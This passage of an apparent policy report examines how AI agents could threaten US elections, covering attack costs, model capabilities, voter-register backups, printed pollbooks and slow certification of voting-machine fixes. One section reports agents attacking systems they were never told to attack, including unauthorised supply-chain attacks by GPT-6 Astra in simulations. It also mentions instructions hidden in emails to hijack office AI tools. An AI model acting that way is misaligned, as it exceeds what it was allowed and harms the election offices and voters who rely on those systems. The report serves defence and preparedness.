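At that price, one run against each of the roughly 10,000 election jurisdictions in the United States would cost about $500,000, which many governments and some criminal gangs could afford. This is only a rough estimate. Slower runs presumably cost more, real networks have alarms, many attempts would fail, and the figure excludes the work of choosing targets and hiding who is behind the attack. But a small county's network may well be weaker than Zero Energy, so some attempts could cost less.

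The reports of real attacks also suggest that costs are falling but give no figures. The NCSC attributed the fall largely to attack software that anyone can get, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin quoted it. The resellers sell illicit access to commercial models.

Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so the most obvious objection to the Zero Energy result, that the safeguards were off, may not hold for long. In the AI Security Institute's internal tests in 2025, the best open models trailed the best commercial ones by 6 to 10 months. The institute later found a smaller gap. If a gap of that size persists, attackers could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2027. Support for this forecast is fairly weak, since the institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat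 the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

### Skill

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to find and repair flaws in their software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but no election authority or election technology supplier.

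Michael Alvarez, a political scientist who studies voting technology, discussed the announcement in *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI* (2026). He quoted a New York Times report that amateurs could often start this kind of work with simple prompts. That claim came from laboratory use by the model's developer.

Outside tests also show rapid improvement, up to a limit. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model-evaluation company Irregular had two models look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. The table gives the share of challenges each model solved.

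| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how well a model will do. The zeros in the last row suggest that the most demanding work still needed human experts.

In the real attacks of 2026, operators needed less skill to begin, but people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The AI tool ARTEX appeared in July and attackers were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. By 24 November, a search of internet data had found 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, 7,596 of which had first appeared after that date in October. Some of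 the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

The NCSC said that these tools gave a typical attacker no capability they could not already get. The 2025 campaign is poor evidence that amateurs can now do an expert's work, because the state-backed group behind it could have hired skilled people instead. In real attacks, agents have so far mainly saved labour.

### A difference of degree or of kind

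About two weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Brennan Center concluded that AI changes the threat only in degree. It noted that election officials have spent years planning for skilled foreign attackers. It also cited security experts with access to Mythos, who said that a human researcher could have found the same vulnerabilities.

Alvarez advised officials to assume that hostile countries already had models like Mythos and would use them during the 2026 election cycle. Whelan, writing in August, saw an urgent institutional gap. Most election authorities have little or no cybersecurity staff or budget of their own, and private companies hold most of the information about threats. The authorities and companies usually talk only when an election is near, and mostly in richer countries. Whelan proposed that civil society groups act as permanent go-betweens.

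Alvarez and the Brennan Center disagree less than their wording suggests. Both want more money for election security, and 75% of the local officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey said their state or local government had not made up for the federal cuts. Both also want Anthropic to extend Glasswing's protection to election software, and both recommend installing software updates promptly. They differ over how well the existing protections would hold up in the meantime.

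To make its case, the Brennan Center would have to show that those protections work against an agent, but so far it has mainly shown that states have adopted them. Researchers can learn from a survey that most states back up their voter registers and require a second proof of identity at login, but not how long a county would take to notice an agent in its network, or whether staff could restore the register before the polls opened. To find that out, they could let an agent attack a copy of a typical county network with the usual staff on duty.

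Alvarez and Whelan would have to show that election offices face a threat that the protections don't cover. For example, an agent might find a vulnerability in election software that the supplier could not fix before voting began, or an election office might turn out to be among the local governments that CISA helped. No such case is public. Alvarez's prediction about 2026 was specific enough to check, and nothing in the early accounts of the midterms confirms it, although some intrusions may still be undiscovered. Whelan's claim that attacks on elections are a matter of "when, not if" has no date, so it is much harder to test. The part of the argument about missing staff and contacts is easier to check and better supported.

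Later events partly support both sides. The autumn attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, as the Brennan Center would have expected. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC itself expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. But a week after reporting the marked rise, the agency responded to the Zero Energy result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

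AI agents seem likely to cause the same kinds of damage to an election office as earlier attackers, such as locked files, altered records and missing websites. However, a small county's best protection may have been that skilled attackers were scarce and had more valuable targets. If agents make skilled attacks common enough, the county loses that protection, even if each attack looks familiar.

### Agents that do damage while pursuing something else

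Whelan was also concerned that an agent pursuing an unrelated goal could cause damage by accident. This hasn't happened in any public case, so for elections it is a forecast. There is stronger evidence that agents sometimes attack things they were never told to attack. For example, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and the AI Security Institute has published an incident report on an agent's unauthorised behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests.

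In September the institute also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with a product or service that other organisations rely on. Since thousands of election offices depend on a few suppliers, an agent that compromised one supplier could affect many offices without attacking them directly.

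An AI agent that damaged election systems by accident, while trying to finish an unrelated task, would have no reason to consider the threat of exposure or retaliation, which can deter a hostile government. It would also have no reason to demand a ransom or announce what it had done, which is how several past intrusions came to light. The damage would come at a random time, so it would be less likely than a deliberate attack to fall on Election Day, but it might fall in a month when nobody was paying much attention. Offline copies of the voter register and printed pollbooks help against both accidents and attacks, because staff can use them without knowing who or what caused the problem.

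An office's own AI tools could also cause damage. The FBI warns that outsiders can hide instructions in an email or invoice and trick an AI tool into following them. It recommends that any tool that reads outside material be unable to change records or settings without a person's approval. For election offices, the voter register is the most important record to protect this way.

### What an agent cannot do from a distance

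A remote agent cannot change the marks on a paper ballot in a sealed box. Suppose a candidate wins a statewide race by 10,000 votes, and someone wants to reverse the result by altering marked ballots. Moving one vote from the winner to the loser narrows the lead by two, so they would have to alter more than 5,000 ballots. If they changed 25 in each box, people would have to open and reseal more than 200 boxes, probably in many different storerooms. Cheaper computing would save almost none of that work.

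An AI agent can't be physically present in counting rooms. When poll workers or auditors count ballots by hand, several people look at the same paper, often with observers from both parties. To falsify the count in many places, an attacker would have to recruit people in each one, and any of them could refuse or report the attempt.

An agent can still try to reach paper ballots through people. It could email or call staff, posing as the state, and tell them to move or destroy ballots. The insiders in Coffee and Mesa counties gave outsiders access to voting systems because they believed in the cause, and an agent might look for people like them. The usual protections are locks, numbered seals, two people present whenever anyone opens a box, and a chain of custody, the record of who held the ballots and equipment and when. Staff who receive an unusual instruction can check it by calling back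 on a number they already know.

Computers can also affect paper ballots before voters cast them. An agent inside an election management system could cause ballots to be misprinted. An agent could also alter a ballot-marking device so that it prints the wrong choice, which only an attentive voter would catch.

After the vote, staff need the ballot manifest, which lists where all the paper ballots are stored and how many are in each batch. Many offices probably keep it as a file on an ordinary office computer, which an AI agent may be able to reach. A copy printed and signed on election night is as hard to alter remotely as the paper ballots.

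## Keeping voting going when computer systems fail

An AI agent that cannot alter paper ballots can still attack the computers used to determine who receives one. Election offices can make such an attack less likely to succeed and prepare polling places to operate without those computers. Two public checklists cover most of this work: CISA's *Readiness and Resilience Checklist for Election Offices* (2024) and the Brennan Center's longer *Preparing for Cyberattacks and Technical Problems During the Pandemic* (Cortés, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020). Both predate AI agents that can break into a network unaided, so some of their steps protect an office less well now than when they were written.

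### Before the election

Securing sign-in comes first. CISA tells offices to turn on multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, for every account. An agent then can't get in with a stolen password alone, however often it tries. Multifactor authentication helps much less if the agent tricks an employee into approving a login, and not at all if it gets in through a vulnerability that requires no account. CISA also tells offices to forbid shared logins and to keep administrators' accounts separate from those for everyday work.

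Offices therefore also have to install software updates, but the two checklists differ on timing. CISA advises offices to fix critical vulnerabilities within 15 days of finding them. Cortés and colleagues recommend freezing non-critical updates to the voter register for 60 days before each key date, because a faulty update could break the register just when people need it. Staff can still install a critical fix during the freeze if someone authorises and tests it. AI agents make the freeze riskier because they may develop a working exploit by October for a weakness that looked minor in September.

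The next step is to separate the election office from the rest of the county's network with a firewall that allows only known connections. Ransomware that starts in the tax office cannot then easily spread to the election office. The firewall does much less against an agent that attacks the election office directly. An intruder who has taken over a computer at one end of an allowed connection, such as the link to the state voter register, can also still use that connection.

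Washington State learned from a cyber incident in 2023 that a county also needs a replacement network. The Secretary of State's office put together "Go Kits", each with a firewall, clean laptops, cables and its own internet connection, so that a county can set up a temporary network separate from the compromised one. The state keeps several kits, and some counties have bought their own, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research.

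Backups limit the damage once an intruder is inside. CISA advises offices to keep encrypted copies offline, going back at least 30 days, and to store the passwords for them somewhere else. Ransomware gangs look for backups and delete or lock the ones they can reach, so that the victim has to pay. A backup on the same network as the voter register will probably be lost with it. An AI agent could search for backups on many counties' networks at once.

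Thirty days may also be too short. If someone secretly alters the register, every later backup contains the alteration, so the office needs a copy made before it. Hackers who broke into the UK Electoral Commission went unnoticed for more than a year. American states keep backups for between a week and five years, most for at least a year. Cortés and colleagues recommend making a new copy every day as an election approaches, without overwriting the previous one. Staff also need to practise restoring the register, because an untested backup may be incomplete or take too long to load.

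A clean copy of the voter list is only useful if someone notices that the current list is wrong. Staff can watch for unusual bulk changes, such as hundreds of new addresses arriving quickly from one source. This catches an attacker who works fast, but an agent with months to spare could make a few changes a day and hide them among the real ones. Confirmation messages probably work better against slow changes. Cortés and colleagues recommend messaging voters at their old contact details whenever someone changes an address online, so that each false change produces a warning. However, some voters will ignore the message, and an intruder who edits the database directly may not trigger one.

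The Brennan Center for Justice's *Voter Registration Database Protections Are Resilient* (2026) adds that early voting and mail ballot requests expose damaged voter records while officials still have time to act. This argument is strong for changes made in September but weak for those made on the last weekend before the election, and an attacker who knew the election calendar could wait until then.

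The office needs a written incident plan that staff have rehearsed, with phone numbers on paper and a way to reach one another when email is down. The plan should specify who may order polling places to switch to paper, and what signs would justify the order. It can shorten an outage, though it won't prevent an intrusion. Small offices will need outside help with all of this. Nearly half of election offices have at most one full-time employee and nearly a third have none, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023).

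### On election day

A printed pollbook is the simplest replacement for an electronic one. Some electronic pollbooks store a full copy of the voter list, so check-in can continue without a connection as long as the tablet still works.

Emergency ballots are preprinted ballots for people whom poll workers have found eligible but who cannot use the voting machines. Officials count them like any other ballot. Polling places where voters mark preprinted ballots by hand already have a supply, but those that rely on ballot-marking devices or print ballots on demand need a separate stock. They may need it even when the voting machines work, because in some places the electronic pollbook writes the card that activates the marking device (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, *Electronic Poll Book Report*, 2023).

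Voters cast provisional ballots when poll workers can't confirm their eligibility on the spot. Each provisional ballot needs a form and an envelope. A poll worker with a good printed voter list should give most voters a regular ballot and keep provisional ballots for doubtful cases. Badly trained poll workers may turn eligible people away, or give everyone a provisional ballot, which creates a queue at the polling place and a backlog at the election office.

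Officials or a court can also keep the polls open later. People already in line at closing time can vote anyway, so an extension mainly helps those who gave up and might come back. In federal elections, the Help America Vote Act requires anyone who votes only because of an extension to use a provisional ballot. Extra hours therefore use more provisional ballot envelopes, which the outage is already using up.

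Election offices have to tell voters about all this, and their websites may be down as well. CISA advises offices to plan and test another way of reaching the public. Local radio, signs on polling-place doors and a phone line would all work without the website. Voters who know in advance which channels an office will use have a better chance of recognising a false announcement that polling places have closed.

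### How late to print the pollbook

Printing the pollbook early gives election offices time to check and deliver it, but the printed copy won't show who has voted since. In 2024, about 23% of active registered voters cast an early ballot in person, based on totals in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). At that rate, in a county of 100,000 active registered voters, a list printed before early voting began would show about 23,000 people who had already voted as still able to vote, and poll workers would have no way to identify them.

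Printing late solves that problem, but a late list also includes any changes an intruder has made to the register. An office can get most of the benefits of both early and late printing by printing late but first comparing the file with a backup from several weeks earlier. The comparison would reveal large numbers of missing or moved voters.

Equipment problems that did not involve an attack disrupted Georgia's primary on 9 June 2020. Some polling places opened late because workers could not get their check-in tablets, called Poll Pads, to work. Some tablets also failed to program the cards that start the voting touchscreens, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. One voter in Fulton County waited three hours and 45 minutes, according to the Election Academy's *Machine Problems, Long Lines Mean Rough Primary Day in Georgia* (2020).

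The tablets were only part of the cause. PolitiFact reported that hundreds of Fulton County's poll workers had backed out and that the county had fewer polling places than usual. But Judge Amy Totenberg found "a system-wide problem" with the tablets going back to a six-county pilot in November 2019, according to WABE's *Legal Battles, Glitches Continue To Swirl Around Georgia’s New Voting System*. Morrison Foerster (2022) reported that the plaintiffs' evidence covered three statewide elections and included waits of up to six hours.

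Georgia's State Election Board had required a printed voter list at each polling place as a backup since February 2020. However, state law required the list to be completed by five days before the election, a day before early voting ended. In *Curling v. Raffensperger* (2020), Judge Totenberg ordered the state to send counties an updated, printable list after early voting closed.

The state objected that three days was too short, that the change would be expensive, and that poll workers would have to learn a new procedure weeks before a presidential election. It also argued that no printed list could be complete, because mail ballots would keep arriving. In her October order refusing to suspend the ruling, Totenberg replied that the state already generated updates on the Friday before an election, and that the printout would contain the same information as the tablets.

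The list would never be complete, as the state said, but a list missing only the last few days of mail ballots leaves poll workers with far fewer doubtful cases than one missing the early votes. The objection about training was stronger, because a fallback that poll workers first see on election morning may not save much time. An appeals court vacated Totenberg's order in October 2022, so it does not bind Georgia or any other state.

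### A county of 100,000 voters

Suppose a county has 100,000 registered voters and 50 polling places, and a quarter of the voters vote in person on Election Day. That is close to the national pattern in 2024, when there were about 2,200 active registered voters per voting location. Each polling place then expects 500 people between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. Suppose 60 arrive per hour until 10 a.m., 30 per hour until 4 p.m., 40 per hour until 7 p.m., and 20 in the last hour.

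If every electronic pollbook in a county fails at 7 a.m. and stays down all day, a poll worker with a printed voter list can check in 40 voters an hour, at about 90 seconds each. Without a list, every voter needs a provisional ballot, which takes a poll worker about five minutes, or 12 voters an hour. These handling times are assumptions, which a county could replace with timings from a rehearsal.

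| What the polling place has | Voters handled per hour | Line at 10 a.m. | Wait for someone joining at 10 a.m. | Line at 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed list split between two tables | 80 | None | None | None |
| One printed list at one table | 40 | 60 people | 1 hour 30 minutes | None |
| No list, four workers on provisional ballots | 48 | 36 people | 45 minutes | None |
| No list, two workers on provisional ballots | 24 | 108 people | 4 hours 30 minutes | 188 people |

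In the last case, clearing the line after the polls closed would take almost eight hours, and many people in line would go home long before then.

The number of tables matters almost as much as the list. A single printed list produces a longer wait than four well-drilled workers with no list. Totenberg's order reflected this by calling for larger counties to have several copies at each polling place. Delaying the switch to printed lists also lengthens the wait. If poll workers spend the first half hour trying to restart the tablets, 30 people will be waiting when they give up, and even two tables with printed lists would not clear the line until 9 a.m.

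The county must also decide how many provisional ballots to stock. If one voter in 20 has a problem that the printed list cannot settle, each polling place needs 25 provisional ballots, or 1,250 across the county. Without printed lists, each polling place needs 500, or 25,000 in total.

Cortés and colleagues suggest that polling places hold enough ballots for more than three hours of peak voting, so that officials have time to deliver more. In this county, 180 people vote at each polling place in three peak hours, so 190 ballots would just meet that suggestion. A polling place with four workers would use them up by about 11 a.m., and the county would have to send out another 15,500 during the day.

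The guide's own estimate was much higher, at 40% of registered voters, or 40,000 in this county. That is more than the number of people the county expects to vote in person on election day. The estimate was for November 2020, a presidential election during a pandemic, when officials could not predict how many people would vote by mail. A stock of 25,000 seems sensible here because it covers a full day of voting without lists, and because many offices can keep unused envelopes for the next election.

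The guide recommends holding enough emergency ballots for 35% of registered voters, though places with a strong history of voting by mail can hold fewer. Many offices can also use leftover mail ballots as emergency ballots.

Staff would then have to check the provisional ballots before the canvass closed. At five minutes each, 25,000 ballots would take more than 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. The printed lists would save nearly all of that work.

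The example assumes that each voter has one assigned polling place. Some counties use vote centres, where anyone in the county can vote at any site. Each site would then need the whole county list, which is 2,000 pages at 50 names a page. Cortés and colleagues suggest that such sites keep an offline device from a different supplier, loaded with the full list. Neither the printed list nor the device would show who had already voted at another site, so vote centres would probably need more provisional ballots than other polling places.

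### How many states require these measures

The most detailed recent figures come from the Center for Election Innovation & Research, a nonprofit that asked every state about its voter register in 2024. Twenty-four states answered, though not every question.

| Measure | States that reported it |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication for the register | 21 of 24 |
| Network monitoring | 21 of 23 |
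| Traffic compared with a normal baseline | 17 of 23 |
| Regular backups | 23 of 23 |
| At least one backup stored offline | 20 of 21 |
| Backups tested | 16 of 21 |
| Printed pollbooks required as a fallback | 8 of the 17 that use electronic ones |
| Provisional ballots required in case pollbooks fail | At least 10 of the same 17 |

States are better at protecting the voter register than at preparing to work without it. The survey may overstate how well protected states are, because those that did not answer could have weaker protections. Sixteen of the 21 states with network monitoring also rely on sensors linked to a national centre that has lost federal money.

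The figure for printed pollbooks is hard to reconcile with the Brennan Center's April 2026 statement that states require backups such as paper pollbooks. Six other states advise or allow local offices to keep them, and some counties do so by choice. In 2020, Cortés and colleagues found formal requirements in 12 states and Washington, DC, at a time when 41 states used electronic pollbooks in at least some places. The share may have risen since then, but the two surveys cover different sets of states.

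Existing rules protect against different problems. For its trial of electronic pollbooks, New Jersey required at least two at each polling place plus a paper register (New Jersey Secretary of State, *New Jersey EPB Certification Regulations*, 2023). California requires electronic pollbooks to run for at least two hours on backup power and bans any connection to the voting system (California Code of Regulations, *System Requirements*, 2024). Backup power helps in a power cut but doesn't protect against corrupted data or faulty software.

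None of these counts shows whether poll workers have practised the switch to paper. In 2024, 47.9% of jurisdictions reported significant difficulty recruiting and keeping poll workers, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025). Someone hired in the last week before an election may never have checked in a voter from a printed list.

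## Finding and fixing flaws in voting equipment

Printed pollbooks and spare ballots can keep a polling place open, but they don't fix flaws in the machines that mark and count the ballots. Researchers have found serious flaws in most of the voting equipment they have examined closely. Manufacturers have fixed some of these flaws, but a county may keep using the old software for years.

### What the examinations found

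In 2007 California's secretary of state hired University of California researchers to examine voting systems from three manufacturers. The researchers had the machines, the manuals and the source code, which manufacturers normally keep secret. They found ways to compromise all three systems. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist who worked on the review, recalled on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that the team could infect one company's touchscreens with vote-stealing software.

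Election officials objected that no real attacker would get weeks alone with the equipment and its source code. The researchers had estimated only what an attacker would need, not how likely an attack was. California withdrew its approval of the systems, then let counties use them under stricter conditions. Georgia used the same touchscreens, which kept no paper record, until the end of 2019 without installing fixes, according to Halderman.

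Georgia replaced them with ballot-marking devices from Dominion Voting Systems, now called Liberty Vote. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University examined the new equipment as experts for the voters in the lawsuit *Curling v. Raffensperger*. The court gave them a marking device and a scanner from Fulton County, and they spent about twelve person-weeks studying them. In July 2021 they concluded that an attacker could make the device print votes the voter had not chosen. Someone who controlled a county's election management system could tamper with every marking device in the county.

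The court kept their report sealed until June 2023. CISA reviewed the findings and published an advisory in June 2022 that listed nine vulnerabilities. According to CISA, an attacker would need physical access to a device, access to the election management system, or a chance to alter files before staff loaded them. The agency had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an election. MITRE, a research organisation working for Dominion, judged the attacks impractical. It assumed that counties strictly controlled access to the equipment, but Coffee County had already let outsiders copy its voting software.

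Participants at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, have been taking voting machines apart since 2017. They have the freest access of any testers, because the machines sit on tables without seals, guards or poll workers. A 2025 demonstration on a Georgia machine, which an Auburn professor had obtained with a court's permission, showed that an attacker could alter what the voter sees, the choices the machine marks or the vote tally, according to *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026).

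Philip Stark, a statistician who developed a method for auditing paper ballots, said at a recent conference that "a vulnerability is not an exploit." He compared a flaw to a key under a doormat, whose presence doesn't mean that a burglar has used it. Researchers have built working exploits in laboratories, but nobody has found evidence that such a flaw changed the result of an election.

The testers had generous access, but an intelligence service could get similar access by buying used machines or obtaining copied software. Reaching the machines that a county uses would be harder, and none of the three examinations tested whether an attacker could do that.

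### Why known flaws stay

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the manufacturer, and often CISA, before telling the public. The manufacturer then writes a fix. Customers could install a fix for ordinary office software the same day, but voting equipment also needs certification, which is official approval after testing against a standard. The approval covers only one exact version.

At the end of federal testing, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) keeps a verified copy of the software and its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Officials can check for tampering by comparing this fingerprint with the one on their own machines. But a fix also changes the fingerprint, so it needs approval. Even replacing a discontinued Dell desktop computer in one company's system required a change order from the EAC.

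A minor change to voting equipment takes four steps, according to Georgia's lawyers in *State Defendants' Response to the Court's Order* (2020). An accredited laboratory first tests the change and decides whether it is minor. The laboratory then writes a report, the manufacturer submits the change, and the EAC approves it. Georgia took this route weeks before the 2020 presidential election, after staff found that some screens failed to show all the candidates for a Senate seat.

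A larger change counts as a new version and needs more testing. The Election Assistance Commission reports that it received the application for Verity Vanguard 1.1, a modified version of a Hart InterCivic system, on 7 August 2025 and certified the system 323 days later, on 26 June 2026. By comparison, CISA recommends 15 days for critical fixes to office systems.

An entirely new system takes even longer. It may face 6,000 to 8,000 tests, which typically cost the manufacturer about $1 million, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026). The laboratory that tested VxSuite 4.0, made by the nonprofit VotingWorks, issued its first test plan in February 2025, according to *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 EAC Certification Test Plan As Run* (Bickley, 2026). The EAC approved the final test report 18 months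 later.

Most states do their own review after federal certification. Texas examined the original Verity Vanguard in September 2025, two months after it was certified (Mechler, 2025, *Voting System Examination of Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0*), and approved it in April 2026.

If a fix requires new equipment, it also has to wait for a purchase. Louisiana chose a supplier in 2018, but the governor cancelled the contract because of errors in the bidding, and the state still uses its paperless machines. It expects to award a new contract at the end of 2026.

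Georgia has still not installed version 5.17 of Dominion's software, although the update is free and the EAC certified it on 16 March 2023. The update was meant to fix several of the flaws that Halderman and Springall had found, and a separate one that can expose how people voted. Halderman complained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades* (2026) that the state had never made such fixes part of its routine maintenance.

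On 1 October 2026 Georgia's State Election Board voted to require the update, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026). This was 33 days before the election and less than two weeks before early voting. The board also wanted copies of the machines' hard drives for itself and federal departments, which would have put more copies of the software into circulation. In late October the secretary of state's office said there had been no significant updates since 2019.

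Refusing to update every machine in the state that late was probably sensible, because a faulty update could have stopped the vote. Leaving the old software in place throughout 2025, when Georgia had no federal general election, is much harder to justify.

### A fix released in April

The table shows when a county would have a fix on every machine if the manufacturer submitted it on 1 April 2026, seven months before the midterms. The date depends on whether the laboratory classes the fix as a minor change or a new version. These estimates allow six weeks for the laboratory and the EAC to handle a minor change, or 323 days for a new version, the time Verity Vanguard 1.1 took. They then add eight weeks for the state's approval and six for the county to update and check its machines.

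| Step completed | Minor change | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer submits the fix | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Federal approval | 13 May 2026 | 18 February 2027 |
| State approval | 8 July 2026 | 15 April 2027 |
| Every machine updated and checked | 19 August 2026 | 27 May 2027 |

Federal law requires offices to send ballots to military and overseas voters 45 days before a federal election, which was 19 September in 2026. Before then, staff must use the final software to lay out, proofread and print the ballots. If that work starts on 24 August, the minor change arrives with five days to spare. If the state took ten weeks instead of eight, the county would miss that start date. The new version would arrive almost seven months after the election.

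In practice, there is often less time to update voting machines. Many states hold primaries between May and August, and staff cannot update machines that are in use or locked away in case of a recount. Pre-election testing follows ballot layout, and if a machine's software changes after staff have tested and sealed it, they must test it again.

Whether a fix arrives in time therefore depends largely on how the laboratory classifies it. Many of the minor changes the EAC has approved recently concern hardware, such as a new power cord or a larger memory drive. A security fix that alters how the software works may not qualify as minor.

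States can shorten their own part of the approval process. Washington State's *Emergency approval* rule, in the Washington Administrative Code, allows the secretary of state to speed up testing if leaving a system unmodified could materially affect the security of an upcoming election. This power is sensible, but testers in a hurry may miss a new fault.

### The old standard and the new one

The federal standards are the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, or VVSG. States choose whether to require them, and most do in some form. Nearly all the equipment now in use meets version 1.0, from 2005, or something older. The EAC adopted version 1.1 in 2015, but no manufacturer submitted a system for it.

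| | VVSG 1.0 | VVSG 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2005 | February 2021 |
| First system certified | About three years later | July 2025 |
| Software independence | Not required; paper record optional | Required |
| Outside networks and wireless | Allowed with safeguards | Banned |
| Sign-in for critical tasks | A password can be enough | Multifactor authentication |

In Princeton CITP's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified*, the computer scientist Andrew Appel argues that old versions of the VVSG were weak on security because they did not require modern engineering against fraudulent software or altered vote databases. He had doubted that a standard could produce better machines, but when he examined the first Verity Vanguard for Texas, he found its security nearly "state-of-the-art for consumer grade devices", with a few flaws. This is one expert's opinion of one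 system, but Appel has studied voting machines since 2004 and has criticised most of them.

Appel acknowledges that certification to 2.0 still depends on the laboratory's skill. The new standard also does little to speed up fixes, because a change to a 2.0 system goes through the same approvals.

Very little equipment certified to VVSG 2.0 is in use. By October 2026 the Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* page listed four such systems, two of them versions of Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard. Hart says Rankin County, Mississippi, was the first place to choose Vanguard for federal and state elections. Six places in Virginia were due to start using it in November 2026, according to Hart's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard*, and Hart also reports that counties in Washington State have adopted it. Other places may have adopted 2.0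 equipment, but the total is a tiny share of the country's election jurisdictions.

The 2.0 systems from ES&S and Liberty Vote, two of the biggest suppliers, were still in testing in late November, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026). Counties that want to stay with those suppliers have to wait for 2.0 machines. Some state laws also name outdated standards, which may prevent counties from buying 2.0 machines.

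The EAC forecasts that counties will replace about 16% of voting equipment by the 2028 presidential election and 54% by 2032, though not always with VVSG 2.0 systems. Most American voters will therefore probably use equipment designed to the 2005 standard for at least one more presidential election. Replacing all voting equipment in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion.

### What AI does to the calendar

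AI speeds up attackers but not most of the process for approving fixes. If an agent as capable as Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in a voting system in August, its operator might have an exploit within days, while the fix would take months to reach the machines. AI also makes old flaws cheaper to exploit. In 2026, a Princeton researcher spent about $20 on AI to exploit the unpatched ballot-secrecy flaw in Georgia's software.

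Attackers need a copy of the software to search it this way, and the insider breaches of 2021 put some copies into circulation. Even with an exploit, they would have to get it onto machines that are normally offline.

Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that security experts used it to find a flaw in the logistics software of an independent body that provides election information. Such software doesn't need federal certification, and neither do results websites or most voter registers, so their owners can install a fix as soon as it is ready. Searching these systems for flaws is therefore likely to improve security sooner than searching scanners.

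The best time to look for flaws in equipment that needs certification is before it is certified, because a manufacturer that finds 30 flaws before submitting a system can fix them all in one round of testing. According to slides from the Election Assistance Commission (2026), a defence law for 2026 now requires penetration testing of voting systems, in which testers try to break in. AI agents could make those tests cheaper and more thorough, but the laboratories would need people who can judge the findings.

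There is still no public sign that any election authority or equipment supplier has joined Project Glasswing, despite Alvarez's appeal in *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*. Joining may matter less now that other companies' models have caught up with Mythos Preview, but the safeguards on public models can also block legitimate security work.

Outside researchers face a different obstacle, since most manufacturers keep their source code secret. VotingWorks publishes its code, so anyone with an AI agent, including an attacker, can search it for flaws. Publishing probably favours the defenders if VotingWorks can get its fixes approved quickly, but much less so if each approval takes ten months.

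### When no update can be installed in time

An election office that cannot install a fix before the election can make the flaw harder to reach. Offices usually isolate the equipment, keep it under physical control and test it before the election.

An air gap that isolates the election management system, scanners and marking devices from outside networks blocks the remote attacks that AI agents are best at. But staff still carry ballot layouts to the machines on removable drives, and CISA's advisory on Georgia's equipment listed altered files as one way to attack it. Staff can reduce this risk by using new drives for each election and never plugging them into an ordinary office computer.

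Physical control means protecting voting machines with the same locks, seals and two-person rule as ballot boxes. When Gibson asked about the DEF CON findings, a Georgia election official answered that counties store their equipment securely. Physical control keeps strangers out unless staff let them in, as happened in Coffee County. It is also hard to maintain outside the warehouse, because machines often sit at polling places before the vote. In 2026 Princeton CITP published a post titled *Voting machines left unattended, as usual*.

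Staff can also compare the digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of the certified version, and the EAC helps states do this. A match shows that nobody has replaced the software, but it doesn't show that the machine is safe from the known flaw, because the certified version contains it.

In pre-election testing, staff run ballots with known votes through each machine and compare its totals with the correct ones. This catches honest mistakes well, such as a scanner programmed with the wrong ballot layout. It can miss deliberate tampering, because malicious software could behave correctly during the test and miscount only on Election Day. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Officials can make a voting test harder to recognise by setting the machine's clock to Election Day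 and running as many ballots as a real polling place would, but passing such a test does not replace a hand check of the paper ballots.

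## Choosing a paper ballot

A hand check can correct a machine's count only if the paper shows what the voters chose. Voters who mark their ballots with a pen record their choices directly. A touchscreen computer that prints the ballot could print something different from what the voter chose, and some voting methods leave no paper at all.

### What software independence means

In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST, the US standards agency, called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The definition covers programming errors as well as tampering. The software may still fail, but a failure that changes the outcome has to leave evidence outside the software.

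Under the test in Rivest (2008), *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, a voting system is software dependent if an adversary who has the source code and can secretly replace all the software could rig an election without fear of detection.

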